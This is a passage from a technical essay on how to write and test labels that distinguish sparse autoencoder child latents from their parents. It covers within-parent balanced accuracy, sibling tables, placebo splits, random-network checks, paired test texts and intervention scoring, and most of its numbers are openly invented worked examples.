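| Clarity, GPT-2 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Clarity, Gemma 2 (16,000 features) | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Labels in the fixed language were much shorter and more consistent than plain English labels. They were almost as good for writing texts that activate the feature, but somewhat worse for recognising such texts. Boggust and colleagues describe the two kinds of label as equally accurate overall, though plain English had the higher detection score in every autoencoder they tested. Some of the difference may arise because the explainer saw 20 examples when writing plain English and only ten when using the fixed language. The models also had to learn the language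 from a brief description, and they sometimes misused or misread it.

A language with fewer possible labels gives more consistent labels, but it also makes it easier for two different sibling latents to end up with the same one. Boggust and colleagues see identical labels as an advantage because they help researchers find duplicates, such as two "Advertisement" features from different layers that got exactly the same label. Their test measured how often the label of a single feature repeats, so it doesn't show how often different siblings share a label. The language also has no way to express "not", so the exclusions in the template would have to go elsewhere.

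A small study with people by Boggust and colleagues had more encouraging results. They gave 24 AI experts labels for 12 features. For each label, the experts wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss, which measures whether a reader can tell what activates the feature from what almost does. The fixed language matched or beat plain English on nine of the 12 features. The researchers had picked features with accurate labels in both forms, so the study compares the forms only when both are accurate.

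If a feature depends on particular words, the distinguishing clause should quote them and leave out remarks about what they usually mean. One feature responded to "expected to", and its plain English label added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. Relying on that remark, one expert wrote a near miss that quoted the phrase without anticipating anything, but the feature responded strongly. Another feature responded to times followed by "p.m.". One reader of its plain label left out "p.m.", while everyone who saw the fixed version included it.

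But a clause can be too short. One feature responded to days of the week within full sentences, but its fixed label gave only the category. Many experts wrote single words such as "Monday", which barely activated the feature. The plain label, which mentioned specific events, led them to write longer phrases that activated it more strongly.

A form with fixed parts and free wording avoids some of these problems. It has a set place for the difference, and the explainer can still quote a word, name a subject or describe a grammatical pattern. Ma and colleagues also propose a label made of components. The parts need to fit the latent, however. EleutherAI's form suits the footnote latent better, which would give the label "activates on footnote numbers in the context of court opinions".

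## Scoring the label against the parent and siblings

To test a differential label, the researcher gives a scorer the label and a set of texts that the explainer has not seen. Some of the texts activate the child, and the others activate the parent but not the child. The scorer reads the texts one at a time, in random order, and decides whether the label fits each one.

### The within-parent score and the gain

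The within-parent score is the scorer's balanced accuracy on these two sets. If the scorer accepts $a$ of the child's $n_c$ texts and $b$ of the $n_p$ parent-only texts, the score is

$$W = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{n_c} + 1 - \frac{b}{n_p}\right)$$

Suppose each set for the appeals latent has 50 texts. Given the label "Legal proceedings in which a party asks a higher court to review a lower court's decision", the scorer accepts 45 of the child's texts and 10 of the parent-only texts. It correctly classifies 90% of the first set and 80% of the second, so the within-parent score is 0.85.

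The scorer then reads the same 100 texts with the parent's label, "Legal proceedings". It accepts 49 of the child's texts and 48 of the parent-only texts, so it classifies 98% of the first group and 4% of the second correctly, for a score of 0.51. The gain over the parent's label is 0.85 − 0.51 = 0.34.

Scoring the parent's label as well can reveal differences between the two sets that have nothing to do with appeals. A label that fits the whole parent should score about 0.5. But if ten of the parent-only texts were too fragmentary to recognise as legal, the scorer would reject them whichever label it had, and the parent's label would score about 0.59. A researcher who looked only at the child's score would not notice the problem.

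A poor label for the parent inflates the gain. Suppose the parent's label were "Criminal trials", and the scorer accepted 20 of the child's texts and 40 of the parent-only texts. The parent's label would score 0.30 and the gain would rise to 0.55, although the child's label had not improved. It is therefore better to report both scores, and to count a parent's score below 0.5 as 0.5.

The gain also doesn't show whether the contrastive prompt improved on the child's stand-alone label, so the researcher has to score that label on the same texts. If the scorer judged that all 50 of the child's texts and 43 parent-only texts matched the stand-alone label "Court cases and judicial decisions", that label would score 0.57, which is 0.28 lower than the differential label.

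With only 50 texts in each set, chance has a noticeable effect. The variance of a share $p$ measured on $n$ texts is $p(1-p)/n$, so the standard error of the child's score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{50} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.035$$

The range within two standard errors of the score is 0.78 to 0.92. The standard error of the gain depends on how often the two labels lead to different decisions on the same text. If the three texts the scorer rejects with the parent's label are among those it rejects with the child's label, the standard error of the gain is about 0.036, so the gain is probably between 0.27 and 0.41. Using the 100 child texts left for scoring in the invented sample and 100 parent-only texts would cut the standard error of the score to 0.025.

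### How many of the accepted texts belong to the child

Balanced accuracy gives the two sets equal weight, but most of a parent's texts usually don't activate a particular child. The appeals latent is active on a fifth of the parent's texts, so 500 of those texts would include 100 that activate it and 400 that are parent-only. At the measured rates, the scorer would accept 90 of the 100 and 80 of the 400. Only 90 of the 170 accepted texts, or about 53%, would activate the appeals latent.

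That is much better than the parent's label. With the parent's label, the scorer would accept 98 of the child's texts and 384 others, so only about 20% of the accepted texts would be right. But almost half the results of a search for appeals using the child's label would still be wrong. To keep that share to a tenth while still accepting 90% of the appeals texts, the scorer could accept at most one in 40 of the parent-only texts. The same score of 0.85 would mean that only 31% of the accepted texts were right for a child that is active on one in eleven of the parent's texts, and about 4% for a child active on one in a hundred.

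Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) examined this weakness of balanced accuracy in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. In one check, they took a label that fit a unit perfectly and made it too general by making it also cover as many random wrong texts as right ones. A good measure should then give a clearly lower score. On real units, balanced accuracy fell noticeably in only 54% of cases, compared with more than 99% for the F1 score. They also tried labels for real broader categories, such as "animals" for a unit that responds to dogs, and got essentially the same results.

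The weakness affects rare units. If a unit is active on a share $p$ of the texts, the added texts make up $p/(1-p)$ of the negatives, and balanced accuracy falls by half of that. For the appeals latent, the fall is 0.00005 in ordinary text, where $p$ is 1 in 10,000, and 0.125 among the parent's texts, where $p$ is a fifth. Oikarinen and colleagues found that on units active on more than a tenth of inputs, every measure they tested was sensitive to the extra texts except recall, which doesn't depend on negatives. This is a good reason to score a child within its parent and, if the child covers only a small part of its parent, to report a second measure at the natural rates.

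F1 is a suitable second measure. It is twice the number of correctly accepted texts, divided by the sum of the number accepted and the number that should have been accepted. The child's label scores 180/270, or 0.67, and the parent's label scores 196/582, or 0.34.

### A table for the whole family

A sibling table shows which wrong texts a label fits, which the within-parent score doesn't show because it combines them all into one number. To make the table, the researcher collects a set of texts for each child, leaving out any text that activates more than one child, and has the scorer try every label on every set. In this invented table, each set has 50 texts and the numbers show how many the scorer accepts.

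| Label | Appeals texts | Jury-selection texts | Plea-bargain texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | **45** | 2 | 4 |
| Jury selection | 1 | **46** | 2 |
| Plea bargains | 9 | 3 | **44** |
| Parent: legal proceedings | 49 | 50 | 48 |

Good labels give high numbers on the diagonal and low numbers elsewhere. The appeals label rarely fits a sibling's texts, yet the scorer accepted 10 of the 50 parent-only texts as matching it. If an eighth of the parent-only texts are about jury selection and another eighth are about plea bargains, texts on those two topics account for fewer than one of the ten mistakes on average. The rest must come from parent-only texts that activate neither sibling, perhaps motions asking the same judge to reconsider a ruling. The researcher should look at those texts before rewriting the clause.

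The plea-bargain label has a different problem. It fits 9 of the appeals texts, while the appeals label fits only 4 of the plea-bargain texts, possibly because many people who appeal had pleaded guilty earlier and a label such as "Defendants who plead guilty" covers them too. Scoring the appeals label alone would not reveal this, because the mistake is in its sibling's label.

If two siblings have the same label, their rows will be nearly identical. In the bottom row, a parent's label that fits only half of one child's texts suggests that the label is too narrow or that the child has the wrong parent. The table grows quickly with the number of children. Testing the eleven San Francisco latents with 50 texts per child would take 6,050 decisions, plus 550 for the parent's label.

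### Forced choice among siblings

The scorer can choose between several texts instead of accepting or rejecting each one, as in Goodfire's neighbour test. For its main score, Goodfire used a simpler version with one activating text and one distractor, and noted that this version weakly penalises latents that respond to several unrelated things. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) applies the method to image features. GPT-5.6-Terra reads a feature's description and predicts which of two images activates the feature more strongly.

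Anthropic published two related tests in August 2024. In one, the contrastive evaluation, Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly (2024, *Circuits Updates*) started with a list of concepts such as sarcasm, photosynthesis and the taste of coffee. They prompted a model to write two sentences for each concept, one involving it and one as similar as possible without it. For each feature that was active on only one sentence of a pair, the judge saw texts that activate the feature, along with the most active tokens and their strengths, and chose the sentence it thought activated the feature. Random guessing would be right half the time.

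They designed the test because features were often active on one text but not another when their apparent meaning fitted both. Their example is a "flower" feature that is active on a description of one kind of flower but not another. They recognised that either the feature or the interpretation could be at fault, and the same applies when a child feature is inactive on some appeals.

Lindsey and colleagues' second test, the sort evaluation, is closer to the problem of telling siblings apart. The judge sees examples of two features and one new text, and decides which feature the text is more likely to activate. They wanted to find out whether a judge can distinguish the meanings of features within a cluster of similar ones. But to compare autoencoder designs, they used the version with randomly chosen pairs, which are much easier to tell apart than siblings.

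In both tests, the judge works from examples and never sees a label, so the results measure how clear the features are. To test the labels, the researcher can replace the examples with the siblings' labels and ask the judge which label fits the text best. If the judge sorts the siblings' texts well from examples but poorly from labels, the labels probably leave something out.

Forced choice can make a vague label look good, as it may have done in Goodfire's neighbour test. Suppose a scorer rates how well texts fit "Court cases and judicial decisions" from 0 to 100. The child's texts average 85 and the parent-only texts 75, with both sets of ratings normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. If the scorer accepts every text rated above 50, it accepts nearly everything, and the within-parent score is about 0.50. But if it has to pick the child's text from a pair with one text of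 each kind, it is right 76% of the time. With three parent-only texts alongside the child's, it is right 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

A scorer that chooses between labels can also pick the right one by elimination. Suppose the jury and plea-bargain labels are precise but the appeals latent still has its vague stand-alone label. When the scorer reads an appeals text, the two precise labels clearly don't fit, so it chooses the vague one. It could choose that label correctly for every appeals text even though the label doesn't mention appeals. The parent's label would work just as well, so the researcher can check for this problem by replacing the child's label with the parent's and running the test again. Any success that remains comes from the siblings' labels.

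Some yes-or-no tests are partly forced choice. If the scorer sees a whole batch of texts and is told that half are positive, it can rank them and mark the top half as positive. The within-parent test therefore shows one text at a time and does not mention the proportion of positives.

The two kinds of test are still useful together. A label that does well in forced choice but scores near 0.5 on yes-or-no decisions contains some of the right information but doesn't specify where the scorer should separate yes from no. Paulo and colleagues point out that a scorer's probabilities for its possible answers show how certain it is. The researcher can use these probabilities to check whether a stricter cutoff would correct the yes-or-no decisions, as long as the cutoff is chosen on texts that aren't used for the final score.

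### Controls

A label could score 0.85 within the parent for reasons other than a good distinguishing clause. Each control in the table changes one part of the test. The scores are invented.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | Score for the appeals latent |
|---|---|---|
| A sibling's label in place of the child's | Any narrow legal label would score well | 0.44 |
| The distinguishing clause without the shared part | The shared part does the separating | 0.84 |
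| A list of words in place of the label | A few keywords would work as well | 0.74 |
| The explainer's own texts in place of held-out ones | The label fits mainly the texts the explainer read | 0.96 |
| A second scorer | The score depends on one model's reading of the label | 0.83 |

With the jury-selection label, the scorer accepts 1 of the 50 appeals texts and 7 of the parent-only texts, so the label scores 0.44. A sibling's label will often score below 0.5, because the sibling's own texts are among the negatives. If the jury-selection label scored 0.7, the scorer might be relying on the length or completeness of the texts, or the two siblings might be hard to tell apart.

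All the texts in a within-parent test activate the parent, so the shared part of the label should have little effect on the score. The clause "a party asks a higher court to review a lower court's decision" should score about as well alone as in the full label. If it scores much worse, the shared part probably contains some of the difference, as "appellate cases" would. The shared part helps only on near misses from outside the parent, such as the footballer's appeal.

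The score for the word list comes from the earlier counts for "appellate". A rule that accepts any text containing this word correctly classifies 50% of the appeals texts and 97.5% of the parent-only texts, which gives a score of 0.74. The researcher should choose the words from the explainer's texts and then test them on the same held-out texts as the label. A proper list would have more words and would probably score higher than "appellate" alone.

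A label can be correct even if a word list scores as well, because the latent may respond to particular words. But if the label describes a legal idea and one word predicts the latent equally well, the score is poor evidence that the latent responds to the idea. To tell which it responds to, the researcher needs texts about appeals that lack the word and texts on other subjects that contain it.

Oikarinen and colleagues recommend evaluating an explanation only on texts that weren't used to write it. Delisle and Tan went further and took the texts for writing and evaluation from separate articles, with about 500,000 tokens in each set. In the invented example, the scorer accepts 29 of the 30 child texts that the explainer saw and 1 of the 20 parent-only texts, for a score of 0.96. The score drops to 0.85 on new texts, which suggests that the explainer fitted the label partly to details of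 its own sample, though with samples this small, some of the drop could be due to chance.

If a researcher uses held-out texts to choose between labels, the chosen label's score on those texts will tend to be too high. If ten labels were equally good and their sampling errors were independent, each with a standard error of 0.035, the highest score would be about 0.05 too high on average. The real bias would be smaller because labels scored on the same texts share some of their error, but the final score should still come from texts that weren't used to choose the label.

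A second scorer matters most when one model both writes and tests the labels, because that model may infer more from its own wording than another scorer would. Delisle and Tan avoided this by having Qwen and Mistral test each other's descriptions. Running the same scorer again only shows whether it is consistent, and it can misinterpret a label the same way each time.

### A placebo split

A label can pass all the controls even when the child doesn't differ from its parent in any way a label could state. *DECODE* calls one version of this "incoherent splitting", in which the boundary between two features is arbitrary, as when two features respond to arbitrary subsets of mathematical terms. Researchers can estimate how often such children would get a passing label by creating some on purpose.

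This placebo split extends the random split suggested earlier for checking the prompt. It is a proposed control, not an established test for feature labels, and it works as follows:

1. Collect the texts that activate a parent and randomly assign each whole document to one of two halves. Each half is the set of activating examples for a false child.
2. Give the explainer 30 texts from one half and 20 from the other, in the usual prompt. Fill the places for siblings with more texts from the other half.
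3. Choose or revise the label exactly as for a real child.
4. Score the label on 50 new texts from each half and apply the usual pass mark. An answer of "none visible" counts as a fail.
5. Repeat with many parents.

The share of false children that get a passing label estimates the false-positive rate of the whole procedure.

The closest published argument is in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so it found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *Dead Salmons* recommends running an interpretability method on a system known to lack the mechanism in question. The systems it proposes are mostly networks with random weights, whereas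 the placebo split keeps the trained network and randomizes the groups of texts.

The false-positive rate is easy to calculate in the simplest case. Suppose the pass mark is 0.6 and a label fits half of the parent's texts, whichever false child they belong to. With 50 texts in each set, the label passes by chance about 3% of the time. If the researcher tries ten such labels on the same texts and keeps the best, at least one passes about 25% of the time, assuming the labels are independent. Revising labels repeatedly, or using passages from the same court opinion in both the prompt and the test, could raise the rate further. The placebo includes all of these effects as long as the false children go through every step that the real ones do.

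Suppose 6 of 100 false children pass, and so do 180 of 300 real ones. The placebo rate of 6% is the share of false children that pass, not the share of the 180 labels that are wrong. If real children with no difference to state also pass at this rate, 94% of them should be among the 120 that failed, so there are at most about 128 of them. At most about 8 of these would have passed, or around 4% of the 180. With only 100 false children, the placebo rate has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points.

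*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) also tests many descriptions at once. One model proposes differences between texts from two language models, and another rates held-out texts against each proposal without being told which model wrote them. The study then uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass. The same correction would suit a large batch of child labels, but it needs valid p-values, and the p-values are invalid if the researcher used the test texts to choose the labels.

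A placebo can't detect every kind of error. If law reports are much more common among the child's texts than among the parent-only texts, the label "Formal legal writing" could pass for the real child. The same label would rarely pass for a false child, because a random split puts about the same share of law reports in each half. The placebo rate is therefore closer to a minimum for the rate of mistaken passes. A harder placebo could use a false child that is unrelated to any feature but has the same mix of sources as the real child.

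### Random networks and small gains

Even a label that passes all these tests may describe a pattern that the language model never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained them on versions of the models with random weights, and on a control in which every token got fresh random noise each time it appeared. An open-source pipeline then labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing.

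In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was larger in the smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in one-layer models. Labelling scores can therefore sometimes distinguish trained models from random ones, but a high average isn't enough to show that the latents reflect learned computation.

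This seems to be because random networks still keep information about which token they are reading. Their latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens, such as "trainers" or "papers", which is easy to predict from a label. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some still had accurate labels. Heap and colleagues caution that autoencoders may well capture more from trained models than from random ones, even though the average scores don't show it.

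Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got a similar result by randomizing parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or kept the decoder's directions close to random ones, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 on automated labelling, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. These scores came from a single run, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the partly random versions clearly did well.

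Neither study tested pairs of parents and children, but the same problem could arise there. In a random network, a parent might respond to "court" and "appeal" and its child only to "appeal". "The word 'appeal'" would then be an accurate differential label with a large gain, even though the network had learned nothing about the law. A gain shows that the label predicts when the child is active, but not that the model learned the distinction. A researcher could measure how much of a typical gain depends on training by running the same procedure on parents and children from a randomised model. If gains averaged 0.05 in the trained model and 0.04 in the random one, most of the gain could come from token patterns like this.

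Small gains may also be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the tests in SAEBench five times with different random seeds on the same autoencoder, which has about 65,000 latents. The automated labelling score averaged 0.839 over 1,000 latents, with a standard deviation of 0.004. To be 95% confident that two autoencoders differ after one run each, a researcher would need a gap of

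$$t_{0.025,\,4} \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93 \times 0.004 \approx 0.016$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation and $t$ allows for having estimated it from only five runs.

When Chanin used the same 1,000 latents every time, the standard deviation fell to 0.002, so a gap of about 0.008 would be enough. Fixing the latents helped less on the three other autoencoders in the audit, and on one it made no visible difference. Fixing them still makes sense when comparing two prompts or explainers, because it removes one source of noise with no extra work.

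These thresholds apply to averages over 1,000 latents, and the score for a single label is much noisier. In the appeals example, the standard error of the gain was 0.036, so a gain of 0.03 for one child could easily be luck. An average gain of 0.03 over 1,000 children would almost certainly be real, because averaging would reduce that part of the error to about 0.001. But it would still mean fewer than two extra correct decisions in 50, on average. It could also come from a few children with large gains and many with none, so the distribution of gains is worth reporting along with the average.

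The audit also tested damaged autoencoders, this time with 200 latents. The real autoencoder scored 0.790, and one with random weights and the same number of active latents scored 0.694. SAEBench gives the scorer ten negative texts and four positive ones, and Chanin describes the score as agreement with the right answers, so a scorer that rejected all 14 would get about 0.71. The random autoencoder's score is therefore no evidence that its latents had useful labels. In the within-parent test, rejecting every text would score 0.5, no better than guessing.

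Shuffling the decoder's directions left the score at 0.790. The labelling test uses only the encoder's activity, so it can't show whether a latent's direction has the effect on the language model that its label suggests. The within-parent score can't show this either, however large the gain.

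## Testing the label on new text and by intervention

A clause can score well on collected texts because it describes something that usually accompanies the real difference. For instance, several judges often hear an appeal together, while a single judge handles most other proceedings. Suppose 90% of the appeals latent's texts mention a group of judges and only 5% of the parent-only texts do. The clause "several judges decide the case together" would then have a within-parent score of 0.925 with an ideal scorer, even if the latent responds to appeals regardless of the number of judges. Collecting more texts would mostly add cases in which the two go together, so the researcher needs new texts that separate them.

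### Pairs that differ only in the clause

In a paired test, a language model called the writer is given only the label and writes pairs of short texts. Both texts in a pair fit the shared part of the label, but only one fits the distinguishing clause. Their wording is otherwise as similar as possible. The researcher runs both texts through the language model under study and its autoencoder, and records which latents are active. The test doesn't use a scorer, so the result doesn't depend on how a second model reads the label.

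The table shows three invented pairs for the appeals latent, with the words that differ in bold. The two parent columns give the expected activity on the bold words, and the other columns give the expected activity anywhere in the text.

| Pair | Text | Parent | Parent, with absorption | Appeals | Jury selection | Plea bargains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | The company asked **a higher court** to overturn the ruling on its lease. | On | Off | On | Off | Off |
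| Lease | The company asked **the same judge** to overturn the ruling on its lease. | On | On | Off | Off | Off |
| Jurors | **A higher court** reviewed the questions for potential jurors. | On | Off | On | On | Off |
| Jurors | **The trial judge** reviewed the questions for potential jurors. | On | On | Off | On | Off |
| Plea deal | She asked **a higher court** to cancel her deal to plead guilty. | On | Off | On | Off | On |
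| Plea deal | She asked **the prosecutor** to cancel her deal to plead guilty. | On | On | Off | Off | On |

The lease pair tests a request to the same judge, which might explain why the scorer wrongly accepted parent-only texts earlier. The other two pairs use the siblings' subjects, jurors and plea deals. If the appeals latent were active on all legal text except text about those subjects, it would stay inactive on all four texts in those pairs.

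The words that differ should come early, because in a language model of this kind, a latent's activity on a word depends only on that word and the ones before it. Adding "on appeal" to the end of a sentence, for example, can't change the latent's activity on any earlier word.

Suppose the writer produces 20 pairs. The child is active only on the appeal in 13 of them, on both texts in two, on neither in four and only on the other text in one. It is therefore active on 15 of the 20 appeals and inactive on 17 of the 20 other texts, for a balanced accuracy of 0.80. Its activity differs between the two texts in 14 pairs, and in 13 of those it is active on the appeal, as predicted. If the clause were irrelevant, the probability of a result at least this good would be about 0.001, provided that the pairs aren't all variations on one sentence.

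A writer that sees only the label doesn't know which rival explanations the researcher has in mind. To test the number of judges, the researcher can show it both clauses and request texts that fit one but not the other:

- A single appeal judge will decide whether the verdict stands.
- Three trial judges will reach a verdict together.

A latent for appeals should be active only on the first sentence, and a latent for groups of judges only on the second. Ronge and colleagues similarly tested a supposed coffee latent on an unusual combination of words, "cup of poison".

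### What absorption changes

If the appeals latent has absorbed part of the parent's role, the parent will be inactive on "a higher court" and active on "the same judge". A researcher who required the parent to be active on both would reject a correct label. If the sibling latents have also absorbed parts of that role, the parent will be inactive on "potential jurors" and "plead guilty" too.

As with the contrast texts, the simplest solution is to use the parent from a smaller autoencoder. A much larger one might also work. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that small autoencoders learn one latent for a whole family, while medium-sized ones learn a latent for each combination of parent and child, and so lose the latent that matches the parent's activity. Large ones should learn separate latents for the parent and each child. The paper acknowledges that this theoretical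 prediction seems to conflict with the splitting and absorption that researchers have observed, so the researcher should check that the parent is active on appeals before relying on it.

### Texts written from the label alone

The paired test builds on generation scoring, which EleutherAI tried in 2024. A language model reads a label and writes ten texts that should activate the latent, and the score is the number that do. EleutherAI tested 300 labels for a GPT-2 autoencoder with about 131,000 latents and found that a significant fraction did not lead to activating texts. It suggested that the model writing the texts may have been too weak, or that the labels may have left out context required for the latent to activate.

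Generation scoring penalises labels that are too broad. Given only "Legal proceedings", a writer that covered the parent's range evenly would mention an appeal in roughly two of ten texts, so the label would score about 2 out of 10 for the child. But the penalty depends on how the researcher counts successes. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, have a model write five sentences that should activate a feature and five neutral ones. A label passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. Five sentences written from the parent's label would have a $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%, chance of including at least one about an appeal. The neutral sentences would have nothing to do with the law, so one appeal would be enough for the parent's label to pass for the child.

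Generation scoring is much worse at detecting labels that are too narrow. Every text written from the label "Appeals against criminal convictions" might activate the appeals latent, even though the label misses 40% of the texts that activate it. EleutherAI warned of the related problem that generated texts can miss part of a latent's range. For the latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a writer might produce only examples with "don't". The researcher therefore still needs the collected texts, which include the appeals that the narrow label misses.

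Paired texts can also expose a label that is too narrow if the writer changes each part of the clause in turn. For "Appeals against criminal convictions", one contrast text should be about a trial that ends in a conviction, and another about an appeal in a civil case. The feature would be active on the civil appeal, which the label excludes. EleutherAI found that 2024 models were poor at writing near misses, texts that almost fit a concept, but current label-testing agents write them routinely. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires at least 80% of the near misses to leave the feature inactive and at least 80% of the other texts to activate it.

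### When the latent is unreliable

If the child is inactive on a generated appeal, the label may be wrong, or the child may miss some appeals. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure the second problem separately. They show a writer 15 activating examples of a feature, without any label, and have it write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these texts that activate it.

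Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for Gemma 2 2B autoencoders with about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. In one of the largest autoencoders, though, 82 of the 1,347 tested latents with a labelling score of at least 0.9 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. This low sensitivity doesn't seem to come from poor generated texts, because people judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for a control group of real examples.

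This gives the paired test a baseline. Suppose the appeals latent is active on 75% of the appeals written from its label. If it is active on 80% of the texts written from its examples, the label leaves out little, but if that figure is 95%, the label probably leaves something out. Tian and colleagues found in early trials that adding an automated description to the examples made the generated texts less likely to activate the feature. They think the descriptions were sometimes too general.

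A test can also fail because the generated texts are too short. When Tian and colleagues shortened features' own examples to about 20 tokens, many of the features no longer activated on them. They excluded these features and rare ones, which removed between 51% and 79% of features in the larger autoencoders. Their averages therefore describe the more common and simpler features, and a narrow child may well be less reliable. Before running a paired test, the researcher should cut the child's real examples to the length of the generated texts and check that they still activate it.

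### Supposed reasoning features

The most thorough attempt to break feature labels with new text concerns reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested features that seem to respond when a model reasons step by step. The study later appeared at the machine learning conference ICML as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

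Researchers usually find such features by comparing their activity on worked solutions and on ordinary text. But worked solutions also contain many words like "wait" and "let", so a feature that responds to those words would pass this comparison too. Comparing child texts with parent-only texts has the same weakness.

Ma and colleagues studied 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning and ordinary web text. They inserted a few of each feature's most activating words or short phrases into ordinary text, which they call token injection. This made between 45% and 90% of the features significantly more active, depending on the combination.

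These percentages include some small effects. In the 14 combinations that the study reports in most detail, 44% of the 1,400 candidates showed a large effect, 30% a medium or small one, and 26% little or none. The study also tried several ways of inserting the words and kept each feature's strongest result, which makes some effect more likely by chance. Still, the large effects alone show that activity on reasoning text is weak evidence of a reasoning feature.

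For features that passed this test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed a pattern that the feature might really be detecting. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- ordinary text that fits the pattern but contains no reasoning, which counted if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts
- paraphrases of strongly activating reasoning texts that keep the reasoning but change the wording, which counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum

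Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three successes of each kind. Of the 248 features tested this way, none met the study's definition of a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 with high confidence as responding to something else. Many responded to phrases that introduce an explanation, such as "Let's break down". One counterexample was a complaint about a noisy coffee machine, written in the same conversational style.

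The study's definition of a reasoning feature is very strict, though, because a long search will find a few counterexamples to almost any label. If a good label fails on about 10% of carefully written texts, a writer who tries 50 will find at least three failures about 89% of the time. Ma and colleagues also caution that a feature may mix wording with some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning may be spread over many features. For a child label, it is better to fix the number of texts in advance, report the share that fail, and run the same test on the parent's label.

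Both kinds of counterexample can test a label that distinguishes a child from its parent. The researcher can insert "appellate" into texts that activate only the parent, for example by changing "The judge sentenced the driver" to "The judge sentenced the appellate driver". Inserting an equally odd word, such as "maritime", provides a control, since any strange insertion might disturb the model. The researcher can also paraphrase real texts that activate the child, describing a higher court's review without "appeal", "appellate" or "overturn". If inserting "appellate" activates the child and the paraphrases don't, the child responds to vocabulary, and a better label would be "the word 'appellate' in texts about legal proceedings".

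Theory also gives a reason to expect children that respond to particular words. Ma and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which a behaviour always comes with one fixed cue, while everything else about it varies in many ways. A penalty on total activity preserves the cue but suppresses the varied part, and the surviving share of that part shrinks exponentially with the number of ways it can vary. For example, the word "appellate" could act as the fixed cue in text about appeals, which people can describe in many ways. The analysis covers an idealised autoencoder, so it shows how such children could arise but not how often they do.

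### Whether the child changes the output as predicted

All the tests so far concern what activates the latent. A latent also has a decoder direction, and researchers can amplify the latent by adding more of that direction while the model writes. Paulo and colleagues use this for intervention scoring, which measures how well a label describes the change in the model's output. If $z$ is the label, $t$ is a normal continuation of the prompt $x$ and $t_I$ is one written with the latent amplified, the score is

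$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log p(z \mid t_I) - \log p(z \mid t)\big]$$

Here $p(z \mid t)$ is the probability that a scorer model gives to the label $z$ after reading the text $t$. A positive score means the amplified text makes the label more likely.

A strong enough intervention makes any latent look easy to describe, because the model ends up repeating a few words. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, which they define as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change:

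$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_I(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

They adjust the amplification of each latent until $\sigma$ is within about 10% of a chosen value. In a small test without this matching, Ma and colleagues amplified three supposed reasoning features, each at twice its maximum activation. Accuracy on a set of graduate-level questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature. Without a common measure of strength, we can't tell whether the features differ in their role or whether some of the interventions simply did more damage.

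When the interventions were equally strong, latents from trained autoencoders had clearly higher intervention scores than random directions, whose effects were hard to describe even in late layers. The intervention test is therefore a useful addition to the within-parent score, which ignores the decoder.

To adapt intervention scoring to a parent and child, the researcher amplifies each at the same strength on the same prompts, and scores the shared part of the label and the clause separately. Paulo and colleagues take their prompts from texts that activate the latent, cut off at the first active token. For the appeals latent, many of these prompts would already be about appeals, so the model might continue with an appeal whichever latent the researcher amplified. Taking prompts from texts that activate only the parent avoids this. The scores in the table are invented.

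| Amplified latent | "Legal proceedings" | "A party asks a higher court to review a lower court's decision" |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Parent | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Jury selection | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Unrelated latent | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Amplifying either the appeals latent or its parent shifts the output toward legal text by about the same amount. On the clause, the appeals latent scores 1.1 higher than its parent. The scores are natural logarithms, so amplifying the appeals latent makes the clause about three times as likely as amplifying the parent does. Scoring the whole label at once would make this difference harder to see, because the shared part fits both latents.

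If the two latents are in the same autoencoder, amplifying the child alone may raise only the clause, because the legal part of the effect may come mostly from the parent's direction. Amplifying both is closer to what happens in ordinary text, and the result can be compared with that of amplifying the parent alone.

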